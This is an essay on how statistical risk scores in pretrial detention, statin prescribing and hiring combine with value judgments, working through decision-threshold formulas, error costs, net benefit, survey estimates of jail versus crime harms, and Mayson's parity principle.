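# Prediction and Value Judgment in Decisions Made with Risk Scores

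## What a risk score says and what a decision also needs

A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a stated event is for one person, such as a defendant missing a court date, a patient having a heart attack or an applicant getting through a hiring process. Courts, hospitals and employers use such scores when they decide what to do about the person. The practice dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board and scored prisoners by marking each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors and adding up the marks. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of 25 men with fewer than five.

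A forecast of this kind does not determine what to do. The parole board still had to decide how many new crimes it would accept to spare other men years in prison, and data on past cases could not answer that. A popular view is therefore that the statistical tool should predict and the person should supply the values. Part of this view's appeal is that it leaves people something to do once the tool forecasts as well as they can. But it combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

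### Three decisions

A judge in an American court must decide what happens to a defendant between arrest and trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the options: release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. Some courts give the judge scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors concerning age, the present charge and past record. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the US project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the tool predicts three events: a missed hearing that leads the court to issue a warrant or respond in a similar way, a new arrest before trial, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The first two events each get a score from 1 to 6, and the third gets a flag that is either present or absent.

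These events are the PSA's target outcomes, the recorded events that its builders set out to predict. A new arrest counts whether officers take the person into custody or issue a citation, so the same score covers both minor and serious charges. The score does not reflect what a month in jail would do to the defendant's job or children, or how much risk a community should bear from people whom no court has convicted.

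When a doctor and a healthy patient are considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, they can use an estimate of the patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The American guideline of 2026, which Khan and Eaton summarise in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, uses a set of equations called PREVENT-ASCVD to make this estimate. The guideline recommends drug treatment at a risk of 5% or more. From 3% to just under 5%, it considers treatment reasonable after doctor and patient have discussed it. The equations leave out some facts that would change the probability, such as a family history of early heart disease or pre-eclampsia in a past pregnancy. They also leave out side effects and how the patient feels about taking a pill every day for decades, which don't affect the probability but matter a great deal in deciding whether to act on it. A doctor may well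 raise both kinds of consideration together, and they are easy to confuse.

The third decision is an employer's choice of whom to interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied nearly 90,000 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. According to MIT Sloan, the firm rejected about 95% of applicants on the résumé alone. The researchers trained models to estimate whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer after an interview. The target outcome therefore depends partly on the firm's own later choice, and it doesn't measure performance in the job (though among the small group of hires with ratings on file, higher scores did seem to go with better ratings). It also doesn't measure who gets a chance. A conventional model would have cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees from 9.4% to 4.2%, while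 a model that favoured applicants about whom its estimate was less certain would have raised it to 24.3%. Neither model predicts whether the fall to 4.2% is a harm, or how serious a harm it is.

### Payoffs, recommendations and overrides

In all three cases somebody has to add payoffs. A payoff is how good or bad an action is overall if a given outcome follows. Releasing a defendant who then turns up for trial has one payoff, and releasing a defendant who commits an assault has another. A value judgment is a judgment about what matters and how much. Estimating how likely an assault is is a matter of prediction, but deciding how much worse it would be than three weeks of needless detention takes a value judgment. Error costs are the harms of acting when it was not needed (a false positive) and of not acting when it was (a false negative). The payoffs determine the decision threshold, which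 is the probability above which acting is better than not acting. An omitted payoff is something that the decision does or should take into account but that the target outcome does not measure, such as the patient's dislike of daily pills.

A score becomes a recommendation, meaning an action the tool proposes, when somebody applies a threshold or a table to it. The PSA uses a table called a Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to conditions of release. Each local system must write its own matrix before it starts using the tool. For statins, the guideline sets thresholds at 3% and 5% risk. A recommendation therefore already contains somebody's value judgment. The American Heart Association's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) sets the lower threshold at 3% on the grounds that, in prevention trials, the benefit of statins exceeded the potential harm at that level of risk and above. Comparing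 benefit with harm requires weighing strokes against side effects.

An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. APPR states that the PSA "does not replace judicial discretion". *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time in the first randomised field trial of the tool. The court record does not show why a judge overrode the recommendation. The judge may have a different view of the payoffs, or may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the tool lacks. The judge may also have made a prediction mistake, which is a choice based on a wrong estimate of risk given the information the judge had.

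### A model of prediction and judgment

The best-known formal account of this division of labour comes from economics. In the textbook treatment of choice under uncertainty, a decision-maker picks the action *x* with the highest expected payoff *u*(*x*, θ), where θ is the state of the world. A prediction narrows down θ, and the textbook takes *u* as known. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, drop that last assumption. Somebody has to work out what each action would be worth in each state, and they call this work "judgment". Their example is a bank looking at a credit card transaction. If the bank is sure that the transaction is legitimate, or sure that it is fraudulent, it knows what to do. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad to approve a fraud. (Some of that is a factual matter, such as how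 many customers leave after a refusal, so "judgment" here is somewhat wider than value judgment.)

The simplest version of the model has two states and two actions. The safe action yields *S* in either state. The risky action yields *R* or *r*, where *R* > *S* > *r*. The decision-maker does not know which of the two it yields in which state, and the probability that it yields *R* in any given state is *v*. In medical imaging, the safe action is an invasive examination, which is costly but settles whether there is a cancer, and the risky action is to skip the examination based on a scan. For the judge, detention can be the safe action, if "safe" means only that the payoff does not depend on what the defendant would have done if released. The model assumes that *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* ≤ *S*, so someone who knows nothing chooses the safe action. It also assumes that if the risky action is right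 in only one of the two states, neither state is likely enough to justify taking it without knowing the state.

For illustration, let *R* be 10, *S* 6, *r* 0 and *v* one half, and let the two states be equally likely. With neither prediction nor judgment, the decision-maker gets 6. Perfect prediction alone also yields 6, because knowing the state doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the risky action is worth in it. Judgment alone, if it were free, would yield 7, since one time in four the risky action is right in both states. Perfect prediction and free judgment together would yield 8.

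But judgment takes time. In each period of thinking about a state, the decision-maker reaches an answer only with probability λ, and delay shrinks the payoff by a discount factor δ. Agrawal and colleagues combine the two into one number, λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ), which is close to 0 when payoffs are very hard to work out and 1 when they are obvious. Thinking through a state multiplies the expected payoff by λ̂. With a prediction, the decision-maker thinks only about the state that will arise and expects 8λ̂, which exceeds the safe option's 6 once λ̂ passes 0.75. Without a prediction, some of the thinking goes to a state that never arises, so thinking beats the safe option only once λ̂ passes about 0.89.

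So when payoffs are hard to work out, but not too hard, prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that better prediction raises the return on better judgment. In the example, this holds up to a λ̂ of about 0.94. Above that, a decision-maker without a prediction finds it worth working out the payoffs in the second state whenever the first favours the risky action. Quicker thinking then helps with both states, whereas a decision-maker with a prediction needs to think about only one. Prediction and judgment therefore become substitutes, so better prediction lowers the return on better judgment, and the gain from having the prediction falls from about 1.17 to 1 as λ̂ rises to its maximum. The paper's abstract includes only the condition that judgment must not be too difficult, but the proof shows that it must not be too easy either. Bail seems to be a case where payoffs are hard to work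 out, which would mean that a better score makes the judge's weighing more valuable, but nobody has measured λ̂ for a judge.

When there are many possible states, people can write some judgments down in advance. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a machine can act in common situations, where somebody already knows the best action, and in situations too obscure to predict, where a default will do. People still need to judge the cases in between, which are predictable but not yet thought through. Better prediction adds to those cases, but it also gives people a reason to work out the best actions and program them. A Release Conditions Matrix records judgment of this kind, which a committee exercised once for thousands of future defendants.

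The model gives weaker support than it may seem to the claim that people contribute the values. It assumes that only humans can do judgment, and the paper defends this by remarking that, beyond rudimentary experiments, no AI of the time could work out a utility function that resides with humans. In the basic version, the decision-maker loses what they learn about payoffs after each decision and has to think afresh about every case, which rather favours case-by-case judgment. The model also leaves out mistakes about payoffs, since thinking either produces the right payoff or produces nothing yet.

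### How well the tools predict

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical rules would do at least as well as clinicians when both had the same data and the question had a short list of possible answers. Later meta-analyses support him. Recht cites one by Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons, in which statistical rules were ahead by at least five percentage points in 46%, the two were within about five points in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in under 6%. A second, of 48 comparisons, favoured statistical rules in 52% and clinicians in 10%. For crime, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments, found that tools predicted violent offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgment did.

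Recht thinks the contest is close to rigged. If evaluators score each forecaster by the average over many cases, and all cases with the same recorded data must get the same prediction, then the best prediction for each group depends only on how often the outcome occurred in that group. If the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and result, the best prediction equals that rate. A method that counts past cases will therefore be hard to beat as long as the future resembles the past. Meehl knew the obvious objection and illustrated it with a now-famous example, in which a table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but an observer notices that he has broken his leg. Meehl answered that one should check how often such exceptions turn out right, again on average.

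A tool can predict at least as well as people and still predict fairly poorly. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools with values from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools put roughly three in ten of these pairs in the wrong order. Comparisons with working judges are mixed. In simulations on bail data, an algorithm did much better than the judges, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own and tended to be too harsh. Part of the difference may be that the first tool was a custom-built algorithm, while the PSA is a nine-factor checklist.

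Outside the courts, the performance of prediction tools varies even more. Liu and colleagues describe a sepsis warning model from the company Epic that missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. In the hiring study, Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired 32% of the applicants selected by the conventional model and 27% of those selected by the exploring model, compared with 10% of those selected by human recruiters, though the recruiters may not have been looking only for applicants likely to be hired. Tools predict better than people in some settings but not all, so anyone who relies on that advantage has to show that it exists in their own setting.

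### The claim in five premises

The view that people contribute value judgments rather than better predictions needs all of the following:

1. The tool predicts at least as well as the person.
2. The decision depends on trade-offs that the score does not contain.
3. People do supply those trade-offs, and their departures from the score are not merely errors.
4. They are the right ones to supply them, case by case.
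5. A procedure can keep the two tasks apart.

If the first premise fails, people may still contribute values, but they are also useful as forecasters, so the view's central contrast no longer holds. The second is hard to deny after the three cases above, though how much the missing trade-offs matter surely differs between prescribing a statin and jailing a defendant. The third is an empirical claim that people often assert without evidence. Recht writes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that actuarial evaluations do not capture, which is plausible, but judges also depart from the score when they are tired or fixed on a lurid charge. The fourth is a question of authority as much as of skill, since a legislature or a guideline committee could set the trade-off for everyone. As for the fifth, a judge who reads "detain" on a form receives a forecast combined with somebody else's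 threshold, and may be unable to tell how much each contributed to the recommendation.

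## How the costs of errors turn a probability into a decision

The threshold behind a recommendation such as "detain" follows from the payoffs by a few lines of algebra. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Let C_FP and C_FN be the error costs of a false positive and a false negative, and *p* the probability of the target outcome. Acting turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Not acting turns out to be a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Acting is therefore better whenever

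*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a case is four times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold for treatment is a risk of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Treating five patients who each have a 20% risk leads, on average, to four needless treatments and avoids one missed case, so the harm equals the benefit. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so a doctor can use the formula without putting a dollar value on a stroke, as long as she can say how many needless treatments she would accept to avoid one missed case.

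In law, the formula was first used for criminal trials. John Kaplan published it in 1968, and *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976) goes through his steps. Under this formula, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, points out that this threshold will not necessarily produce ten false acquittals for every false conviction, because the ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is. Similarly, two courts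 that apply the same threshold to risk scores can have very different ratios of needless detentions to missed offences.

### Correct decisions have payoffs too

Kaplan's formula leaves out the two ways of being right. A doctor can treat a patient who needed it (a true positive) or leave alone a patient who did not (a true negative), and neither result need be free of cost. If U is the payoff of each of the four results, acting is better when

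*p* > (U_TN − U_FP) / [(U_TN − U_FP) + (U_TP − U_FN)].

U_TN − U_FP is the utility lost by acting when action was not needed, and U_TP − U_FN is the utility gained by acting when it was. Jellema credits this version to Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), which argues against using mathematical methods at trial.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave doctors the same rule in simpler notation. If *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is *H*/(*H* + *B*). In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of ordering a test first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, treats without testing above the higher one, and tests in between. The range for testing is wider when the test is more accurate and less risky.

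How much the costs of correct decisions affect the threshold depends on the case. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an undetected disease costs 95, a detected and treated one 15, a needless intervention 5, and leaving a healthy person alone 0. Intervening therefore loses 5 if the patient is healthy and saves 80 if the patient is ill, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Counting only the costs of errors would give a similar threshold of 5/(5 + 95), or 5%.

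In criminal trials, the values assigned to correct verdicts can greatly change the probability of guilt required to convict. Jellema reports that Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders compared several proposals that all treat a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal but value correct verdicts differently. The proposals' thresholds for conviction run from 55% to 95%. One proposal assigns 0 to a true acquittal, 1 to a true conviction, −1 to a false acquittal and −10 to a false conviction, which produces a threshold of 83%. Subtracting 10 from all four values leaves the threshold unchanged but makes a false conviction (−20) less than twice as bad as a false acquittal (−11). The ratio between the two errors is therefore not enough to set a threshold without values for the correct verdicts.

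### Judging a tool by its net benefit

The threshold can also help to decide whether a tool is worth using. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a method for this in 2006, called decision curve analysis. It assigns each tool a net benefit, which *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma* (2025) writes as

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ),

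where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, *n* is the number of patients and *p*ₜ is the threshold. The last factor is the exchange rate between errors. *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that it equals the loss from treating a healthy patient divided by the profit from treating a sick one, so a threshold of 20% makes each needless treatment count a quarter as much as a useful one.

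Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will fall ill, and that a tool with a threshold of 20% flags 200 patients, 70 of whom will fall ill and 130 of whom will not. The tool's net benefit is 0.07 − 0.13 × 0.25, or 0.0375, which is as good as finding 37.5 sick patients per 1,000 without treating anybody needlessly. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody has one of −0.125, so the tool is worth using. A doctor who regards a missed case as 19 times as bad as a needless treatment has a threshold of 5%. At that threshold, treating everybody has a net benefit of about 0.053, so a tool is worth using only if its net benefit is higher.

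The AUC does not include payoffs, so it cannot be used to make this comparison. *Decision curve analysis* (2023) describes two prostate cancer models with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUC ranked men better but somewhat misstated their risks, so a clinic could not choose between the models from the AUC alone.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so researchers don't have to choose a single threshold, but they still have to choose the range. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* (2026) used thresholds from 5% to 20%, partly because they lie above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. That reason is doubtful because the threshold formula does not include how common the outcome is. If closer observation is little burden and a haemorrhage is dangerous, the right threshold could well be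 below 3%.

### Why detention is different

For many treatments, the harm of a needless intervention is the main thing to set against the harm of a missed case. Jail is different because a month in a cell is a harm to the defendant whether or not he would have offended. Let *D* be the harm of detention and *C* the harm of the offence it prevents. Detaining costs *D* for certain, and releasing costs *C* with probability *p*. Detention is then justified only if

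*p* > *D*/*C*.

If the detention and the offence are equally bad, the formula that counts only errors gives a threshold of 50%, but this one gives 100%. If the detention is worse than the offence, no probability is high enough to meet this formula's threshold.

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) argue that the calculation has to include the harm to a person detained before trial, even if he would have offended if released. The objection that such a person has no complaint about being in jail applies to convictions, where in theory the guilty person deserves the harm. Before trial, no court has found him guilty, and American law forbids punishment at that stage, so detaining him sacrifices his welfare to the public good.

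In Jellema's example, the threshold for detention depends heavily on whether the harm of holding a dangerous person is counted. He imagines a facility that can hold repeat violent offenders for up to two years, and he sets the harm of failing to hold a dangerous person at 1 and the harm of holding a harmless one at 0.7. If only these errors count, detention is justified when the probability that someone is dangerous is above about 41%. Jellema assumes that holding a dangerous person is half as bad as holding a harmless one, partly because the harmless person also suffers the injustice of being treated as dangerous, and this raises the threshold to about 52%. If holding either person is equally bad, the threshold is 70%.

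Jellema reached these numbers by revising an earlier set, which made a missed offender ten times as bad as a needless commitment and produced a threshold of 10%. He thought that threshold far too low and changed the payoffs until the result seemed reasonable. This can be a sensible way to find out what one believes, but it means the payoffs depend partly on a view about the threshold they are supposed to justify.

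### How bad is a month in jail?

Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure *D* and *C* by asking people. They started from the US Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *United States v. Salerno*, which allows detention before trial when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty. The Court did not explain how to weigh them. Stevenson and Mayson read the doctrine literally and derived two principles from it: detention must prevent more harm than it inflicts, and the harm to the detained person counts in full.

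Economists often measure such harms by asking what people would pay to avoid them, but the answers depend on how much money people have. Stevenson and Mayson instead used an online survey to ask people to compare jail with crime directly. Stevenson describes the design in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast episode from the University of Virginia School of Law. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and being the victim of a crime, to make both vivid. They then chose between, say, a month in jail and being the victim of a burglary. If they chose the month, the next question raised it to a year. After a few choices, they stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. The survey repeated this for robbery and serious assault.

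The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The results were much the same across race, gender and social class. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson add that nearly a third of respondents said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third said they or a loved one had been a crime victim. The medians in both groups were almost identical to the overall medians. This makes it less likely that the answers just reflect ignorance of what jail or crime is like, though having a loved one in jail is not the same as having been there.

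The survey left out murder, rape and domestic violence. Asking how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered is not meaningful, according to a summary of *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* from Penn Carey Law, because almost everyone would accept a lifetime. This gap matters because people probably have these crimes in mind when they defend detention. The method could still cover them if someone were willing to assume how much worse they are than an assault.

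Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth (2021) independently developed the same method and used it to ask whether prison sentences are proportionate to the harm of the crime. They found some that were grossly out of proportion. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, the four researchers report that Bambauer and Roth found women more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant gender difference. The four also acknowledge that people may imagine jail or crime inaccurately, and that the method counts only harm to the person directly affected, not to others such as a detainee's children or a victim's frightened neighbours. Stevenson and Mayson expect such harms on both sides and don't expect them to change the main result, which is plausible but untested.

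### Forty people for one offence

By these medians, jailing someone for a month prevents as much harm as it causes only if it averts one serious assault, ten robberies or thirty burglaries. Stevenson and Mayson compare this with a 2010 validation study of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many American courts use. In the study's highest-risk group, 2.5% of defendants were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would therefore have to jail forty such people for a month to avert one violent rearrest.

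If the offence is as bad as an aggravated assault, detention breaks even only when the risk is 100%, and the risk in this group is 2.5%. Detaining the whole group would therefore do forty times as much harm as it prevented. For detention to break even at a risk of 2.5%, the offence would have to be as bad as forty months in jail.

Rearrest is an imperfect measure of the harm that detention should prevent. Many offences never lead to an arrest, some people who are arrested did nothing, and a "violent" arrest may be for something less serious than an aggravated assault. In The Appeal, Stevenson and Mayson call the 2.5% a rate of violent offending, though it is a rate of rearrest. But the 2.5% would have to be a severe underestimate of the true risk for detention to be justified. If police made an arrest for only one violent offence in four, the true risk would be around 10%, and ten people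 would still spend a month in jail to avert one offence.

The authors themselves raise a more serious difficulty with the principle that the detained person's welfare counts in full. They find it extremely hard to reconcile any discount with the presumption of innocence, yet they admit that in some circumstances it seems unjust not to discount an arrestee's welfare relative to that of a person he has credibly threatened. They leave the conflict unresolved. The formula at least gives the size of the discount needed. If the detainee's suffering has weight *w*, the threshold becomes *wD*/*C*, and detaining the COMPAS group would require a weight of one-fortieth, which is hard to defend for people whom no court has convicted. A much milder discount would be enough to meet the threshold for a defendant who has threatened his former partner and has a 60% chance of attacking her within the month.

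Stevenson and Mayson suspect that existing practice already contains such a discount, because American jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day. That inference is weaker than the survey result. Some of these people are in jail because they cannot afford bail, and others because a court feared they would flee. Judges also have an incentive to detain, as Stevenson says in the podcast. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can get bad press or even lose the job, but nobody can identify the detained people who would have committed no crime if released.

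### The thresholds judges name

Judges rarely have to state a threshold. In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), John Monahan and Eric Silver asked 26 judges to set one for short-term civil commitment, in which a court sends someone to a psychiatric hospital as a "danger to others". The judges chose from five risk classes, taken from a large study of violence among psychiatric patients, and each class came with a likelihood of committing a violent act. As a group, they set the threshold at the third class, with a likelihood of 26%. Individual answers varied greatly, from 1% to 56% according to Jellema.

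Running the errors-only formula backwards shows how bad each of these answers implies one error is relative to the other. A threshold of 26% means that failing to commit a violent person is a little under three times as bad as a needless commitment. At 1%, it is 99 times as bad. At 56%, the needless commitment is the worse error. Judges who agreed completely about a patient's risk could therefore still disagree about whether to commit him, and a better forecast would not resolve their disagreement.

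It is less clear how far these figures can be relied on. The judges could pick only among five values, and they had no actual patient in front of them. A judge who picked 1% may not have meant that he would commit ninety-nine harmless people to stop one violent act. The 26% figure also isn't directly comparable with the survey of jail and crime, since a hospital stay may help the patient and an unspecified violent act may be milder than an aggravated assault. In addition, Stevenson and Mayson asked respondents to imagine themselves in jail because they expected people to discount a stranger's suffering, whereas a judge is always deciding about a stranger.

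### What the formula assumes

A threshold is useful only if it is applied to a calibrated probability, meaning that among people with a score of 20%, about 20 in 100 go on to have the outcome. A rank such as the PSA's 1 to 6 is not a probability until someone attaches observed rates to it, and a label such as "high risk" can mislead badly. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a tool that predicts death in hospital among neurological intensive care patients. The tool slightly overestimated risk at the top of its range, and nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk at the chosen cutoff survived to discharge. The researchers warn doctors not to limit treatment based on that cutoff. A threshold suitable for closer monitoring would be disastrous for withdrawing life support, because a false positive could then lead to the death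 of a patient who would have survived.

The payoffs also have to be comparable. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that in most applications the profit and loss are unknown and impossible to measure. People who are willing to compare harms may still disagree enormously. Jellema cites a survey by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John on the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient considered one needless restraint as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median psychiatrist considered one such failure as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the errors-only formula, the former patient's answer gives a threshold of over 99% and the psychiatrist's gives 12.5%. Other people reject the comparison altogether and consider no value of *D*/*C* relevant, because they believe that the state may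 never jail a responsible adult merely to prevent a future crime.

The detention formula assumes that *p* is the chance that jail will prevent an offence, but a risk score estimates the chance that an offence will happen. These are equal only if jail always prevents an offence that would otherwise happen and has no other effect on offending. More generally, if the outcome has probability *p*₀ without the action and *p*₁ with it, and the action causes a loss *D* either way, acting is worthwhile when (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C* exceeds *D*. A patient can have a very high risk that no available treatment would reduce, yet look like the best candidate for treatment if judged by the score alone.

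Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001) describe a simple way to allow for this in medicine. They start from the largest number of patients a doctor would treat to prevent one event, given the treatment's side effects and costs. The minimum risk that justifies treatment is 1 divided by the product of that number and the proportion by which treatment reduces the risk. A doctor who would treat up to 50 patients to prevent one stroke would therefore treat at a risk of 8% or more if the drug prevents a quarter of strokes, and at 4% or more if it prevents half. The threshold halves because the drug works better, not because her values have changed. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) makes the same point with two curves, which show risk with and without treatment. The best threshold is where the curves cross, which need not be at a round number.

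For detention, the effect is harder to estimate than the risk. Jail keeps a person away from most potential victims for a month, but he can also lose his job, and *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016) notes that innocent defendants may plead guilty just to get out. *Research roundup* (Nam-Sonenstein, 2024) goes further and argues from recent research that detention worsens both crime and court attendance compared with release. Nam-Sonenstein's organisation, the Prison Policy Initiative, campaigns against mass incarceration, so his reading of the evidence may not be neutral. But if detention raises later offending at all, jailing forty people from the COMPAS group for a month would avert less than one violent offence on balance.

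## What the score leaves out: proportionality, culpability and the person's own interests

Detention can lead people to lose their jobs or plead guilty to crimes they didn't commit. These harms matter when a court decides whether to detain someone, but a score that predicts rearrest doesn't include them. Omitted payoffs like these also make it hard to assess the people who use scores. If a judge releases defendants with high scores and jails others with low ones, anyone who counts only rearrests may mistake the judge's other concerns for bad forecasting. Economists call this error omitted-payoff bias.

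A risk score leaves out some outcomes that matter to the decision, such as unemployment after a month in jail or the side effects of a drug. A statistician could in principle build a separate score for each of them, but somebody would still have to decide how many lost jobs are as bad as one robbery. How much an outcome matters can also depend on the person's own aims. A violinist may refuse a drug that can cause a slight tremor, while an accountant with the same risk of illness accepts it. Data on other patients may help the doctor guess what the violinist wants, but her own answer overrides that guess.

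Fairness between groups is harder to include in a table of payoffs for one applicant, because it is a property of many decisions taken together. A firm's rejections can together halve the Black and Hispanic share of its interviewees, though no single rejection does. Desert, or what a person deserves, concerns the past. Whether a thief deserves six months in jail depends on what he did and how far he was to blame. Nothing he does after sentencing can prove the answer right or wrong, so no tool can use desert as its target outcome.

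### Proportionality as a weight and as a cap

Proportionality requires that a restriction not be excessive, which in sentencing usually means not excessive for the offence. A judge can treat it as a weight or as a cap. Suppose that a month in prison causes the prisoner 1 unit of harm and prevents 5 units if he would otherwise have offended during that month. By the formula for detention, an extra month is worthwhile if his risk is above 20%. Suppose also that his offence deserves at most 12 months. A judge who treats proportionality as a weight might count each month after the twelfth as three times as harmful, which raises the threshold for those months to 60%. A prisoner with a 70% risk would then stay longer than 12 months. If the judge treats 12 months as a cap, the prisoner leaves by then, however high his risk.

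Only the weight fits the threshold formula. A cap has to remove some options before anyone compares the payoffs of the rest. Assigning infinite harm to undeserved punishment wouldn't work, because every conviction has some chance of being wrong. The expected harm of any sentence would then be infinite, and courts could never punish anybody.

Under limiting retributivism, the punishment an offender deserves sets a range of acceptable sentences, and the judge may consider other aims, such as preventing crime, only within that range. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, reports that the use of risk assessment in sentencing has generally followed this theory.

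Virginia's practice fits the theory for nonviolent offenders but is harder to reconcile with it for sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that the state's tool for nonviolent offenders can only recommend a lighter punishment. The tool for sex offenders can raise the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on the score. With a 300% increase, an upper limit of four years becomes sixteen. If four years was the most that the offence deserved, a high risk score has raised the limit above what is deserved. A defender of the tool could reply that the offence always deserved up to sixteen years and that lower-risk offenders get a discount, but then the ordinary range is a poor guide to what an offence deserves.

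### Equal risk without a criminal charge

Before trial, no court has convicted the defendant, so there is no deserved sentence to limit detention. Courts still detain people for what they might do. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson imagines a state that runs a risk tool at its motor vehicle office and briefly jails every visitor with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would presumably object. Yet defendants whom Florida's pretrial tool classes as high risk have the same 16% chance of rearrest within six months. If that risk does not justify jailing the visitors, it cannot by itself justify jailing the defendants.

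Mayson therefore looks for some other fact about defendants that would justify the difference, and she finds no clear basis for one in constitutional law, morality or practical considerations. The US Supreme Court does let police search arrested people, list their belongings and take their DNA without a warrant. But Mayson argues that it allows such intrusions only when they serve the criminal case itself, for instance by protecting officers, preserving evidence or establishing who the person is. The Court ruled against police who searched arrested people's phones without a warrant, because none of these needs required it. On this reading, the state may treat defendants specially to stop them from fleeing or threatening witnesses, but a charge gives it no extra power to prevent unrelated crimes.

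From this she derives the parity principle, under which the state has no more authority to detain a defendant to prevent unrelated crime than to detain an equally dangerous person whom nobody has accused. In the threshold formula, a charge can be evidence that raises *p*, but it cannot also lower the threshold for detaining the person charged. The principle therefore rules out giving a defendant's suffering less weight merely because he is a defendant.

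The principle does not set the level of risk that justifies detention. States confine some people without a criminal charge, through quarantine or psychiatric commitment, and Mayson accepts that if danger alone justifies confinement at some level of risk, it justifies pretrial detention at that level too. She infers from current law that the level must be at least a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. In an early evaluation of the PSA, defendants flagged for violence had an 8.6% chance of rearrest on a violent charge in that period. A court would be very unlikely to call that risk substantial in someone who had not been charged with a crime.

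Arguing that a person who has probably committed a violent crime has forfeited some protection means judging what that person deserves before any court has found guilt. The same argument seems to apply equally to a suspect whom prosecutors have not yet charged. Mayson argues, without claiming to have proved parity, that those who reject it owe a much better justification than legislatures and courts have given. The motor vehicle example supports at least that.

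### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia offers the fullest evidence on what judges do when a score conflicts with something it leaves out. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a score to predict who would be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002.

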